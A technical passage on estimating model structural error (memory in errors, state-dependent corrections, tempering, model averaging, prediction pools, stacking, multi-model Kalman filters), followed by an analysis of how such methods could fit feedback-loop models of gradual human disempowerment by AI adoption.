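### Errors with a memory

A constant bias never changes, and ordinary process noise has no memory at all. Many model errors are in between. The usual description is

bₜ₊₁ = φbₜ + noise

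where φ is between 0 and 1. At 0 this is ordinary process noise, and at 1 it is a random walk. The memory matters a great deal for long forecasts, because errors in the same direction add up. If each step's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors simply accumulate, the total after ten steps has a standard deviation of 3.2 when φ is 0 and 7.4 when φ is 0.8.

Amezcua, Ren and Van Leeuwen (2023), in *Using the (iterative) ensemble Kalman smoother to estimate the time correlation*, show how a missing feedback makes a model's errors correlated in time. Their true system is the logistic map, in which a value x is followed by 3.75x(1 − x). The factor (1 − x) is a balancing feedback, though here it is strong enough to make the system chaotic. Their forecast model lacks this feedback because it only multiplies the last value by a constant. For each of a range of constants, they compared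 10,000 one-step forecasts with the truth. The errors were correlated from one step to the next for every constant except one.

They knew the truth in that exercise, but estimating the memory from observations is much harder. φ affects the pattern of the random errors, not their average, so a single observation contains little information about it. Amezcua and colleagues first tried a simple linear system with a smoother, which is similar to the filter but also revises earlier states within a time window. With one memory parameter and an observation at every step, the estimate came close to the true value after 10 to 20 windows of 20 steps, or 200 to 400 observations.

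Amezcua and colleagues then let the memory oscillate as well as decay, which added a second parameter. The smoother settled on wrong values for both parameters while its reported variance shrank, even with an observation at every step. A lack of computing power was not the problem, since the smoother had 200 copies of a model with a single state variable. Repeating each update in many small steps brought the estimates close to the true values. When the true system was the logistic map, they also had to rewrite the parameters in a more convenient form and gradually reduce the size of the steps, and even then the estimates converged extremely slowly.

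Even if φ were known, the correction would not solve the problem of a missing feedback, because it fades during the forecast, like the time-dependent discrepancy in the previous section. With a φ of 0.8, only 11% of the correction remains after ten steps, while the real error in the toy system keeps growing.

### Errors that depend on the state

If the error grows with the state, δ should be a function of the state. Wilkinson, Oakley and O'Hagan (2010), in *Estimating the Model Error in Dynamical Systems*, use an example in which the right answer is known. With u for a random outside input, reality is xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − xₜ² + uₜ, and the model is xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + uₜ, where φ is now an ordinary model parameter. The one-step error is therefore

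δ(x) = (1 − φ)x − x²

When they ran the model on its own and plotted its apparent errors against the state, the result looked like noise. When they corrected the state after every step, a clear curve appeared. The difficulty is that correcting the state requires some idea of δ, and estimating δ requires the corrected states. They solve this by going back and forth:

1. Assume that the model error is pure noise, and use a particle method to generate many plausible histories of the state that fit the observations.
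2. In each history, calculate the gap between every state and the model's forecast from the state before it.
3. Fit a curve to these gaps as a function of the state. This is the new estimate of δ.
4. Generate new histories with this δ in the model, and repeat.

The modeller must fix φ beforehand, because of the confounding described in the previous section.

Wilkinson and colleagues applied a version of this procedure to a model of an Australian river. The model tracks water in the soil, ground and river, but the only measurement is the river's flow. They made δ a linear function of the three water levels, rainfall and potential evaporation, and trained it on 180 days of data from 1975. The table gives a skill score for probabilistic forecasts, where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than always forecasting the long-run distribution of flows.

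| Allowance for model error | 1975, one day ahead | 1975, five days ahead | Same months of 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 73.2% | 60% |
| Process noise only | 81.6% | 79.5% | 81.4% |
| State-dependent δ plus noise | 85.0% | 84.5% | 21% |

The 1975 scores are for the training data. On new data, the state-dependent correction did far worse than no correction, and simple process noise did best. Wilkinson and colleagues think the correction, which had 21 adjustable parameters, was overfitted, because the 180 days contained only one large storm and the model's errors are largest in storms. They also found signs that the error takes a different form in summer than in winter.

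They kept the model's own eight parameters fixed throughout. They write that estimating the parameters and δ together would be preferable, but they suspect that in most problems the data could not separate the two.

The method can work very well if the modeller chooses the right variable. In the toy system, suppose the modeller lets the error in the growth rate depend on x, the share of firms that use the technology, so that the growth rate is g − cx. The true values of g and c are both 0.30. If x is treated as known, ten years of data give an estimate of c with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the filter would detect the missing feedback and could forecast the levelling-off. With five years of data, the standard deviation is 0.23, and the 95% range includes both no feedback and feedback strong enough to stop growth when just under half of firms have the technology.

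### Corrections learned by neural networks

A neural network can represent almost any function, so using one avoids the strong assumption that δ is a straight line. Plazas regards a filter by Nóvoa, Racca and Magri (2024) as the state of the art. The filter forecasts the bias with an echo state network, a type of neural network with an internal memory, so the modeller does not have to specify a formula for it. It also penalises large biases, because otherwise many different biases could fit the same data. Nóvoa and colleagues tested it successfully on simulated oscillators with several kinds of bias. Plazas thinks it still has too many settings to tune for routine use.

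The penalty makes the answer unique by favouring small biases, which may not be the true ones. In the Lorenz-96 experiment with feedback, a strong penalty would push b towards 0 and F towards 8, although the true values were 1 and 7.

Flexible corrections also need far more data. In the toy system, the share has reached 51% after ten years, and the modeller wants to predict its growth rate at 95%. With a straight line for δ, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.03. Adding a squared term, just one more coefficient, raises it to 0.19. The true growth rate at 95% is 0.015, so the second forecast is useless. A neural network typically has hundreds of coefficients or more.

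Weather models can supply enough data to train a network. Ruiz and Pulido's atmosphere experiment used more than 800,000 sets of measurements, although neighbouring sets are similar. An annual series on employment or trust in government may have only 50 values, and it contains no examples of the later stages for a network to learn from.

### Tempered updating

All the methods above require some description of the error. Tempered updating only requires the modeller to decide how much to trust the likelihood. It raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes's rule:

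posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 0.25, four observations count as one. In the coin example, where the only options for a fair coin were 40% and 70% heads, 100 tosses gave odds of about 800 to 1 in favour of 40%. Tempering reduces those odds to about 5 to 1, but they are back to about 800 to 1 after 400 tosses. Tempering slows the growth of false confidence but doesn't change which wrong value fits best, because the power multiplies the log-likelihood of every option by the same number.

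The same happens in the toy system. After ten years the constant growth rate is still 0.233, but its standard deviation doubles from 0.006 to 0.013, so the initial growth rate of 0.30 is 5.3 standard deviations away instead of 10.6. Tempering does keep the estimate closer to the prior, which is an improvement here only because the prior was right. With a prior of 0.30 ± 0.02, the estimate after ten years is 0.252 with tempering and 0.239 without.

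Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, choose the power by how well the resulting posterior predicts each next observation. They show that ordinary Bayesian updating can fail to reach even the best-fitting wrong value in some regression problems, and that a lower power can repair this. Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, let the power fall as data accumulate, using α/(α + n) for n observations, so the data never count for more than α observations. With an α of 10, the standard deviation of g in the toy system would never fall below 0.006. This prevents unlimited confidence, but the modeller has to choose α.

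In a Kalman filter, tempering is the same as dividing the observation noise variance R by η. This is reasonable for a parameter, but it can pull the state estimate towards a faulty forecast. In the car example, an η of 0.25 raises R from 9 to 36 and lowers the gain from 0.64 to 0.31, so the filter places the car at kilometre 266.9 instead of 263.6. If the driver stopped for coffee, the car is really near 260, and tempering has made the estimate worse. A modeller who doubts the equations should rely more on the readings for the position and temper only the update of the speed.

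Some generalised Bayesian filters set the power separately for each observation and lower it when the one-step error is large. This protects the estimate when a passenger misreads a kilometre post. But a missing feedback also causes large errors, such as the constant-growth filter's error in year 10 of the toy system. A filter that gives this observation less weight loses some of the best evidence that the model is wrong.

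## Running several model structures at once

The methods in the last two sections keep one set of equations and correct for its errors. A modeller who can write down several rival structures can instead run a filter for each of them on the same data. This makes a multi-model ensemble, a set of models with different equations that the modeller compares or combines. (The copies inside an ensemble Kalman filter all share the same equations.)

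### A bank of filters

Each model starts with a weight, the modeller's initial probability that it is the right one. When an observation y arrives, the modeller multiplies each weight by the probability that the model's forecast gave to y, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

new wᵢ = wᵢpᵢ(y) / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(y)

In the car example, suppose one filter assumes that the driver never stops and forecasts kilometre 270. A second filter includes an hourly stop that shortens the distance by 10 km, and forecasts 260. For both, the forecast and the reading have a combined standard deviation of 5 km. The passenger reads 260. The probability density at that reading is 0.080 per km under the model with stops and 0.011 under the other, so equal weights become 0.88 and 0.12. A modeller who had been 90% sure that the driver never stops would still be 55% sure. The filter with stops updates its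 estimate to kilometre 260.0 and the other updates to 263.6. With the weights of 0.88 and 0.12, their average is 260.4.

Bach and Ghil (2022), in *A multi-model ensemble Kalman filter for data assimilation and forecasting*, describe this arrangement as one of several ways to combine models in a filter. Its weights are those of Bayesian model averaging, which Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, write as

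p(Δ | y) = Σᵢ p(Δ | Mᵢ, y) p(Mᵢ | y)

p(Mᵢ | y) = p(y | Mᵢ) p(Mᵢ) / Σⱼ p(y | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

Here y is the whole record, Δ is the quantity the modeller wants to predict, and p(Mᵢ) is the initial weight of model i. The marginal likelihood, p(y | Mᵢ), is the probability of the record averaged over the model's prior for its parameters. It equals the product of the model's one-step forecast densities, so a bank of filters computes it while processing the record.

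### Constant growth against self-limiting growth

For the toy system, suppose the bank contains the constant-growth model and a self-limiting one, whose growth rate is g − cx. The self-limiting model matches the true system when g and c both equal 0.30. In the table, the models start with equal weights, every reading equals its expected value, and each model has its best-fitting parameters. The true share in year 20 is 0.955, which the self-limiting model forecasts correctly throughout.

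| Years of data | Log-likelihood gap | Odds for self-limiting growth | Constant model's forecast for year 20 | Weighted average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 12.6 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.4 to 1 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 56 to 1 | 8.4 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 20.9 | 1.2 billion to 1 | 5.3 | 0.955 |

After ten years, the right model has nearly all the weight. After five years, the odds in its favor are only 2.4 to 1, even though the constant-growth model forecasts that 1,060% of firms will use the technology. The weighted average of the forecasts, 380%, is also impossible.

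Distinguishing the structures takes so many years of data because the weights depend only on one-step forecasts. After five years, the two models forecast similar shares for the next year, 24.9% and 24.2%, but their forecasts for year 20 differ by a factor of 11. A modeller who needs the year-20 forecast at year 5 therefore has to make it before the weights are much help.

The table also overstates the support for the self-limiting model, whose extra parameter helps it to fit. The marginal likelihood corrects for this by averaging over all the values of c that the prior allows, most of which fit badly. If the prior for c is uniform between 0 and 1, the odds for self-limiting growth after five years are about 1.2 to 1, down from 2.4 to 1. If it is uniform between 0 and 10, they become 8 to 1 in favour of constant growth. Yao and colleagues point out that widening a prior that is already flat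 over the plausible values has almost no effect on the parameter estimate, yet a tenfold widening divides the model's probability by about ten. After ten years the width of the prior hardly matters, since even the wider one gives odds of about 14 million to 1 for self-limiting growth.

### When every model in the bank is wrong

The weights add up to 1 whether or not the bank includes a good model. Suppose only 60% of firms can ever use the technology, so true growth is 0.30(1 − x/0.6). The bank contains two models, both wrong: the constant-growth model and a self-limiting model with growth g(1 − x), which assumes that every firm will adopt eventually.

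After ten years, the odds favor the self-limiting model over the constant-growth model by more than 40 billion to 1. The self-limiting model forecasts a share of 89% in year 20, when the true share is 58%. The constant-growth model forecasts 300%, so the better model did get the higher weight. But the odds only compare the models with each other and don't measure how good either one is. The forecast-error tests described earlier are more informative. For the self-limiting model, the squared scaled errors around the fit add up to about 25 on average, while a correct model would give about 9.

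When the models are about equally wrong, the weights can strongly favor one of them by chance. Grünwald and van Ommen give the example of a fair coin and two models, which put the probability of heads at 20% and 80%. By symmetry, neither model should get more weight. But 55 heads in 100 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, gives odds of about a million to 1 for the 80% model, and 45 heads gives the same odds for the 20% model. More than a third of 100-toss runs are at least this lopsided. More tosses tend to make the odds more extreme, because the typical difference between the numbers of heads and tails grows with the square root of the number of tosses. With 10,000 tosses, 5,050 heads is an equally ordinary result, and it gives odds of about 10⁶⁰ to 1 for the 80% model.

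Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show that this is the general behaviour of Bayesian model selection. If the competing models are equally wrong, the method gives full support to one and rejects the others in large data sets. If one model is slightly less wrong, the method eventually favours it, but may become overconfident long before it becomes reliable. For example, if the coin really lands heads 51% of the time, 80% is slightly less wrong than 20%. After 100 tosses, there is still about one chance in seven that the odds favour 20% by a million to 1 or more.

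Yang and Zhu studied this because biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from genetic data often get implausibly high probabilities for particular trees. They think a major cause may be that the models being compared are nearly equally wrong. A bank of social models seems likely to have the same problem, since it will usually contain several rough approximations and no model clearly closest to the truth.

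### Letting the weights switch

One response is to stop old evidence from accumulating indefinitely. The interacting multiple model filter, widely used to track moving objects, assumes that the system can switch between models, as an aircraft does when it goes from flying straight to turning. The modeller sets the probability of a switch at each step. With two models and a switching probability of 5%, weights of 1 and 0 become 0.95 and 0.05 before the next observation, so neither model is ever ruled out. The filter also blends the models' state estimates, using the weights and switching probabilities.

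Dynamic model averaging has a similar effect but doesn't require specifying the switches. Before each update, it raises every weight to a power slightly below 1, such as 0.95, and rescales the weights, so past evidence fades by 5% per step. For the fair coin with possible values of 20% and 80%, the odds would keep swinging, typically reaching about 85 to 1 in one direction or the other, instead of growing without limit.

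Both methods estimate the probability that each model is currently correct. This suits an aircraft, because each phase of the flight follows one of the models. It does not help much when no model in the bank is ever correct, although the weights can still change with new evidence.

### Prediction pools

A different approach is to drop the question of which model is true and choose the weights that make the combined forecast as good as possible. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, choose weights that are non-negative, add up to 1 and maximise

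Σₜ log Σᵢ wᵢ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, Mᵢ)

A pool is judged by the log score of its combined forecasts over the past record. Bayesian model averaging multiplies each model's forecast probabilities over the whole record and then takes the weighted average of the products, whereas a pool averages the forecasts at each step and then multiplies the averages. Pooling therefore favors combinations of models that do well at different times, even if one of them has a better record overall.

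In the coin example, the coin is fair, but the only candidate values are 40% and 70% heads. With enough tosses, Bayesian averaging puts all its weight on 40%. The pool puts two thirds of its weight on 40% and one third on 70%, which gives heads a probability of exactly 50%.

Geweke and Amisano tested the method on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. Six models forecast each of 7,324 trading days from 1976 to 2005, using only data from the previous 1,250 days. The best single model, t-GARCH, allows for changing volatility and occasional large shocks. Its log score was 19 points above that of the next best, which corresponds to odds of more than 100 million to 1. Yet the best pool of all six models beat t-GARCH by about 52 points. Choosing the weights each day from past data alone lowered the pool's score by only about 3 points.

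Three models had positive weights in the pool, but the weights were a poor guide to how much each model contributed. Dropping t-GARCH, which had the largest weight, lowered the pool's score by only 16 points. Dropping the model with the smallest weight, which switches between hidden states of the market, lowered it by 31. Equal weights on the three did almost as well as the best weights. Geweke and Amisano also argue that if one of the models were true, a pool would eventually give it all the weight, so a long record in which several models keep substantial weight is evidence that all of them are false.

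The best weights may also depend on circumstances. *Dynamic prediction pools* (Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, 2016) combines two models' forecasts of output growth and inflation between 1992 and 2011, using weights that change over time. The model that included financial frictions, such as limits on borrowing, forecast better during financial distress and worse in calm periods. Del Negro and colleagues report that the weights reacted quickly enough to produce better real-time forecasts than Bayesian averaging, fixed pools or equal weights.

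*Local Prediction Pools* (2021) goes further by making the weights depend on other variables. According to the paper, the main difficulty is learning from limited data how well each model performs under different conditions, reliably enough to extrapolate. This is a serious obstacle in the early years of the toy system, when there is no record of how the models perform once most firms have adopted the technology.

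### Stacking

Stacking is close to pooling but scores the models differently. The modeller leaves out one observation, fits each model to all the others, and records the probability that it gives to the missing one. After doing this for every observation, the modeller chooses the weights that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | all other data, Mₖ)

Yao and colleagues recommend this when the truth is not among the models. They prove no advantage for any particular small sample, but with enough data the weights approach the best possible combination of the models for predicting new observations. (A modeller can replace the log score by another proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest probabilities.)

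In one example of stacking, the data come from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models have the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging converges on the model with a mean of 3, while stacking mixes several models and predicts better except in very small samples.

Yao and colleagues then added more and more copies of the model with a mean of 4, keeping the sample at 15 observations. The stacked forecast did not change, apart from numerical fluctuations, because a copy adds no new combination of forecasts. The forecast from Bayesian averaging with equal initial weights moved towards 4 and became less accurate. At this sample size, the typical odds favouring the model with a mean of 3 over the model with a mean of 4 are about 4.5 to 1, so five copies of the latter are enough to reverse them.

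Stacking has two drawbacks for a filter. Leaving out one year but keeping later years means that future data are used to predict the past, so pools are the more natural choice for data that arrive in order. Yao and colleagues found their usual shortcut for leave-one-out scores unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter. The self-limiting model has two parameters, so the toy system would need about ten years of data, by which time the structure is no longer in doubt.

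Even with more data, pools and stacking also can't produce a forecast outside the range of the individual models' forecasts, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest. In the example where only 60% of firms can adopt, the models forecast 89% and 300% for year 20, so no set of weights can produce the true 58%. The weights also come from one-step forecasts, so they may not suit a forecast ten years ahead. Similarly, the combined forecasts on the COVID-19 hub lost their lead after a few weeks.

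### A Kalman filter with several models

Pools and stacking combine forecasts after each model has made its own. Bach and Ghil combine the models inside the filter, so that all of them start the next step from a shared estimate. Their filter treats each model's forecast as if it were another measurement. For a single quantity, with forecasts xₘ, forecast variances Pₘ, and a reading y with variance R, the estimate is

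x = (Σₘ xₘ/Pₘ + y/R) / (Σₘ 1/Pₘ + 1/R)

More uncertain models and readings get less weight. Bach and Ghil prove that the resulting combination has the smallest variance of any unbiased linear combination, provided that the errors of the models and readings all average zero and are independent of each other.

In the car example, the two models forecast kilometres 270 and 260, each with a variance of 16, and the reading is 260 with a variance of 9. Combining them gives kilometre 262.6. The filter estimates each model's error variance from its past one-step errors, so the no-stops model loses influence if it keeps forecasting badly. A model's weight stays above zero as long as its estimated variance is finite. With several variables, the weights become matrices, so a model can have more influence on the variables it forecasts well.

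Bach and Ghil tested this on the Lorenz-96 model, with 40 variables in a ring. In the artificial truth, the forcing was 8, 10, 12 and 14 in successive quarters of the ring. Each of four imperfect models used one of these values everywhere, so its forcing was correct in only one quarter. An unweighted combination of the models produced forecasts no better than those of the best single model, and its estimates after the update were worse than those of any single model. The weighted filter outperformed the unweighted combination and every single model. It used 20 copies of each model, so each single model was given 80 copies to make the comparison fair.

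In another experiment, closer to the problem of a missing process, the truth now included small, fast variables that interact with the large, slow ones. One model included the fast variables but had the wrong forcing, while the other left them out but had the right forcing.

| Filter | Average error in the slow variables |
|---|---|
| With fast variables, wrong forcing | 0.130 |
| Without fast variables, right forcing | 0.182 |
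| Both models combined | 0.115 |

The combination reduced the error by about 12% compared with the better model. This was a favourable case, because each model was correct where the other was wrong. The filter also had plenty of data for its error estimates. It ran for 10,000 cycles in the four-model experiment, and it did worse than the unweighted combination at the start, before it had identified the less accurate models.

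The reported uncertainty was still too small. Bach and Ghil had to inflate the combined variance, sometimes by a factor of 4, and the problem got worse as they added models. They attribute this to the assumption that the models are unbiased and their errors independent.

### Models that share errors

Independence matters because the formula would otherwise count the same information twice. With one forecast of 270, the original filter put the car at kilometre 263.6 with a standard deviation of 2.4 km. If a second model is a copy of the first, and so also forecasts 270, the formula gives 265.3 with a standard deviation of 2.1 km. The copy adds no information, but it moves the estimate towards the shared forecast and makes it look more precise.

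Real models are rarely exact copies, but partial overlap has a similar effect. Suppose that 20 models have errors of equal size, and that the correlation between any two of them is 0.5. The error variance of their average is then

0.5 + 0.5/20 = 0.525

times that of a single model. Two models with independent errors would do slightly better, at 0.5. Adding more models of the same kind could never reduce the figure below 0.5.

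Climate models share a lot of their content. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by their simulated patterns of temperature or rainfall. They found strong similarities between models that came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* reports that the next generation agreed better with observations, but that its models were not independent of each other or of the previous generation, because most were closely tied to their predecessors and some shared ideas and code with other groups' models.

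Agreement between such models is weaker evidence than their number suggests. If 20 groups all leave out the same balancing feedback, their forecasts can agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction. If the latest climate models share a bias towards stability, as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen argue, agreement among many of them about the Atlantic circulation adds little evidence. A good match to past data doesn't rule out a shared error, because modellers develop and tune their models using the same observations.

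Stacking handles exact copies of a model well, but it can't correct an error that every model shares. The modeller can reduce the problem by counting a family of related models as one, though deciding which models belong to the same family takes judgement.

### Learning from disagreement

An ensemble can be useful even if its weights mean little. After five years of the toy system, the constant-growth model gives a 95% range of about 8 to 14 for the share in year 20. The self-limiting model forecasts 0.955, and the data hardly favour one model over the other. Comparing the forecasts shows that five years of data do not determine the share in year 20, which neither model's own uncertainty would have revealed. Reporting both forecasts is more honest than reporting their average of 3.8, which is unlikely under either model.

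Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2011), in *Pursuing the method of multiple working hypotheses for hydrological modeling*, argue for comparing different model structures in river modelling. They note that in several comparison projects, models that represented the underlying processes quite differently predicted river flow about equally well. Testing several structures covers more of the possible explanations and so gives a better estimate of the uncertainty in predictions.

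The spread between models, however, is only a minimum estimate of structural uncertainty. When only 60% of firms can ever adopt the technology, the true share falls below the forecasts of both models in the bank. A wide spread is good evidence that the structure matters, but models may also agree because they share assumptions. This is a particular concern for processes such as gradual disempowerment, whose later stages are not yet on record.

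The spread is also more informative if the modeller knows which assumption causes it. Whole models usually differ in many ways at once, so Clark and colleagues recommend building them from separate components and testing each component individually with several kinds of data. The two models in the toy system differ in only one feedback, which makes it easy to find an observation that would distinguish them. Suppose that half of the firms in another country already use the technology. The self-limiting model forecasts growth of 0.150 there, while the constant-growth model, fitted to five years of data from the first country, forecasts 0.268. The difference is almost six times the noise in a single measurement. If both countries follow the same rule, one measurement from the second country would be enough to tell the models apart, which was not possible with five years of data from the first.

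## Fitting feedback loops to AI-driven disempowerment

A model of gradual disempowerment is harder to test than the toy system because it has more feedback loops and there is no record of the later stages. Researchers first described the loops in words, and in 2026 some of them wrote equations for parts of the process.

### Systems that depend on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they cannot run without human participation. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI takes over these roles, both kinds of influence weaken, even if each AI system does exactly what its operator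 asks.

In the economy, firms that hand work and decisions to AI undercut those that don't, so wages make up less of national income and households have less influence over what firms produce. People who expect automation also invest less in their own skills, which makes the next round of automation easier. In culture, AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and later systems train on that material, so ideas can spread even if they don't benefit people. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less need for educated and cooperative citizens, and an automated army has no soldiers who might refuse an order.

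Each system can also weaken the others. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for looser rules and try to change public opinion. Even remedies can backfire. For example, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would replace lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it, which would give the state leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

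Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that AI disempowerment scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback. He argues that people organise when they lose jobs or autonomy, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ, so there may be many paths.

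The objection is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss balancing forces such as elections, protest and regulation, but argue that these weaken as AI replaces human participation. They support this with reasons and historical examples, not measurements. Jedlička's examples show that resistance is common, but not that it works, and he notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The two papers disagree about how strong the balancing feedback is and whether it survives when institutions no longer need people. A filter would have to estimate both from data.

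### Formal models from 2026

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, model public trust in government AI, T, and the intensity of controversy about it, S. For a group of identical people, their equations reduce to

Tₜ₊₁ = aTₜ + (1 − a)T₁ − bSₜ

Sₜ₊₁ = (β + γ)Sₜ + αTₜ + (1 − γ)μ

T₁ is people's initial trust, a is how much they follow each other's opinions, and b is how strongly controversy lowers trust. β is the rate at which one controversy triggers others, γ is how well people remember past controversies, and μ is the background level of controversy.

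Controversy lowers trust, and higher trust raises controversy (α is positive), because people may pay more attention when a system they relied on fails. These two links form a balancing loop. The reinforcing feedback comes from controversy causing more controversy, and the system stops recovering from disturbances once β + γ reaches about 1.

Lai and colleagues describe the positive sign of α as a modelling choice rather than an empirical finding. If distrust increases controversy instead, α is negative and the loop becomes reinforcing. The sign hardly matters when the links are as weak as those in their simulations, but it can matter when they are stronger. For example, with a = 0.6, b = 0.1 and β + γ = 0.95, disturbances die out if α is 0.5 but grow by about 6% a step if α is −0.5.

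In the second equation, β and γ can also offset each other. Records of trust and controversy could determine their sum, but not either one alone unless the modeller already knows μ. Lai and colleagues have not calibrated any of the parameters, and they say the model can't make predictions until someone does.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, use three quantities: human cognition H, the quality of shared data Q, and the capability of AI models M. After substituting their formulas for AI-generated content and merging some constants, the equations are

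dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r₁

dQ/dt = cH − duM + r₂

dM/dt = eQ − fuM + r₃

Here u is the share of thinking that people hand over to AI, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are outside inputs such as education. The letters mean different things in each paper. Wu and colleagues conclude that above a critical value of u, the healthy equilibrium becomes unstable and the system collapses into a worse one.

The equations do not support that conclusion. For any constant u above zero, they have only one equilibrium, which is stable. As u rises, the equilibrium moves smoothly to lower values of H, Q and M. The first equation contains neither Q nor M, so data quality and model capability never affect human cognition. The equations therefore omit the reinforcing loop that the paper describes in words. The only loop between different variables is a balancing one, in which more capable models generate more AI content,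 which lowers data quality and therefore capability. Wu and colleagues call the model conceptual and do not claim to have validated it quantitatively. They chose their simulation parameters to illustrate different outcomes.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, study errors that pass between people and AI systems. Writing e for the average distortion in people's beliefs and q for the distortion in AI output, they get

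eₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)αeₜ + μ(1 − κ)qₜ]

qₜ₊₁ = γqₜ + (1 − γ)eₜ

AI supplies a share μ of people's information. People multiply errors by α when they pass them on, and they correct or forget a share δ. A regulator filters out a share κ of AI errors, and γ is the weight that retraining gives to older data. Errors die out if

(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

The reinforcing loop runs from AI output to beliefs and back into training data, but it can't by itself make errors grow. Errors grow only if α is above 1, which means that people amplify errors when they talk to each other. In that case, a larger AI share makes the system more stable, because AI content replaces the conversations that amplify errors. With an α of 1.2, a δ of 0.1 and no regulation, the left side is 1.06 when AI supplies 10% of information and 0.99 when it supplies 50%. Yet Bos and Bosi describe a higher AI share as increasing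 the potential for amplification. Their results are mathematical derivations, and the parameters represent general strengths, not estimates from data.

### One history that fits two structures

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An index of lost human influence, L, rises from 2% to 16% in six years, doubling every two years. AI capability, C, doubles at the same pace. In model A, the loss follows capability. In model B, the loss feeds itself:

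A: Lₜ = kCₜ

B: Lₜ₊₁ = 1.41Lₜ

Both models fit the record perfectly and forecast 64% for year 10 if capability keeps growing as before. But if capability stops growing in year 6, model A's year 10 forecast drops to 16%, while model B's stays at 64%.

Other structures fit the same six years. The table includes one in which the loss follows capability with an average delay of two years, and one in which each cause accounts for half of the growth.

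| Structure | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: loss follows capability at once | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Loss follows capability with a delay | 16% | 23% | 26% |
| Half the growth from each cause | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| B: loss feeds itself | 16% | 32% | 64% |

If a filter included only one of the causes, its reported uncertainty for that cause's parameter would steadily shrink. Including both would let the filter estimate how much growth they produce together, but not how much each contributes.

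Capability can also make two systems look coupled by driving both. Suppose it causes equal losses of economic and political influence, which therefore both double every two years. A model that omits capability could reproduce the political losses by adding 41% of the economic loss to the political loss each year. The fit would be perfect and the estimated coupling would be strong, even though neither system affects the other.

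To tell models A and B apart, a researcher needs cases where AI use and past losses have not risen together. Suppose one country stops expanding its use of AI in year 4, when its loss is 8%. Model A predicts that the loss will still be 8% in year 6, while model B predicts 16%. Sectors that adopt AI late can provide similar evidence. If a sector first uses AI in year 4 and adopts the best systems available, model A predicts a loss of 16% by year 6, the same as in sectors that started early. Model B predicts that a loss starting at 2% in year 4 would reach only 4% by year 6.

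A difference between sectors in the size of the loss is not enough to tell the two models apart. If one sector is twice as sensitive to AI as another, its loss is always twice as large, but both losses double every two years under either model. The comparison also has to last several years, because a delayed effect of capability keeps rising for a while after AI use levels off. The main clue is whether the rise slows or accelerates.

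Countries do not choose their AI policies at random, either. A country that restricts AI may also have strong unions and courts, which protect people's influence in other ways. Its slower loss of influence would look like evidence for model A even if the loss is self-reinforcing. A delay unrelated to such protections would be more informative, such as a system coming out later in one language than in another. If Jedlička is right that regions will adopt AI at different speeds, researchers may get some of these comparisons.

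### A false alarm when people push back

Suppose that the loss does feed itself, but resistance grows with it and would stop it at 40%. With the same values of 2% in year 0 and 16% in year 6, the loss would be 4.4% in year 2 and 8.9% in year 4. Model B gives 4% and 8% for those years, and the differences are well within the error of any plausible index of this kind. But model B forecasts 64% for year 10, while the true figure would be 31%.

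The estimated growth rate hides the omission through parameter compensation, much as in the 1960 population forecast. The loss reinforces itself at a true rate of 0.42 a year, but fitting model B gives 0.35 because resistance has already slowed the growth.

Resistance may also arrive suddenly. Jedlička argues that the ideas behind a movement can spread quickly even when the grievance grows slowly, and that skilled professionals who lose work to AI may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. A filter fitted to data from these years would therefore estimate that protest has little effect, which may be true now but not over the next decade.

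### False reassurance when institutions stop needing people

A filter can also overestimate a balancing force. Suppose various pressures reduce people's influence by 2 percentage points a year, and people win back half of their total loss each year by voting, striking or protesting. The loss then settles at 4 percentage points. After decades of observations, a filter would estimate this recovery rate very precisely. If the pressures double, the model forecasts a loss of 8 percentage points.

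Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that the recovery rate depends on how much institutions need people. Strikes work because firms need workers, and governments make concessions partly because they need taxes, soldiers and officials. If AI reduces that need by four fifths, and the recovery rate falls in proportion from one half to one tenth, the loss approaches 40% instead of 8%. The filter was right about the past, but it treated the recovery rate as a constant, when the rate depended on institutions' need for people, which had hardly changed.

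Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of US output has stayed around 60% for over a century. Because the share has barely moved, even a long historical record contains little information about how its decline would affect other variables.

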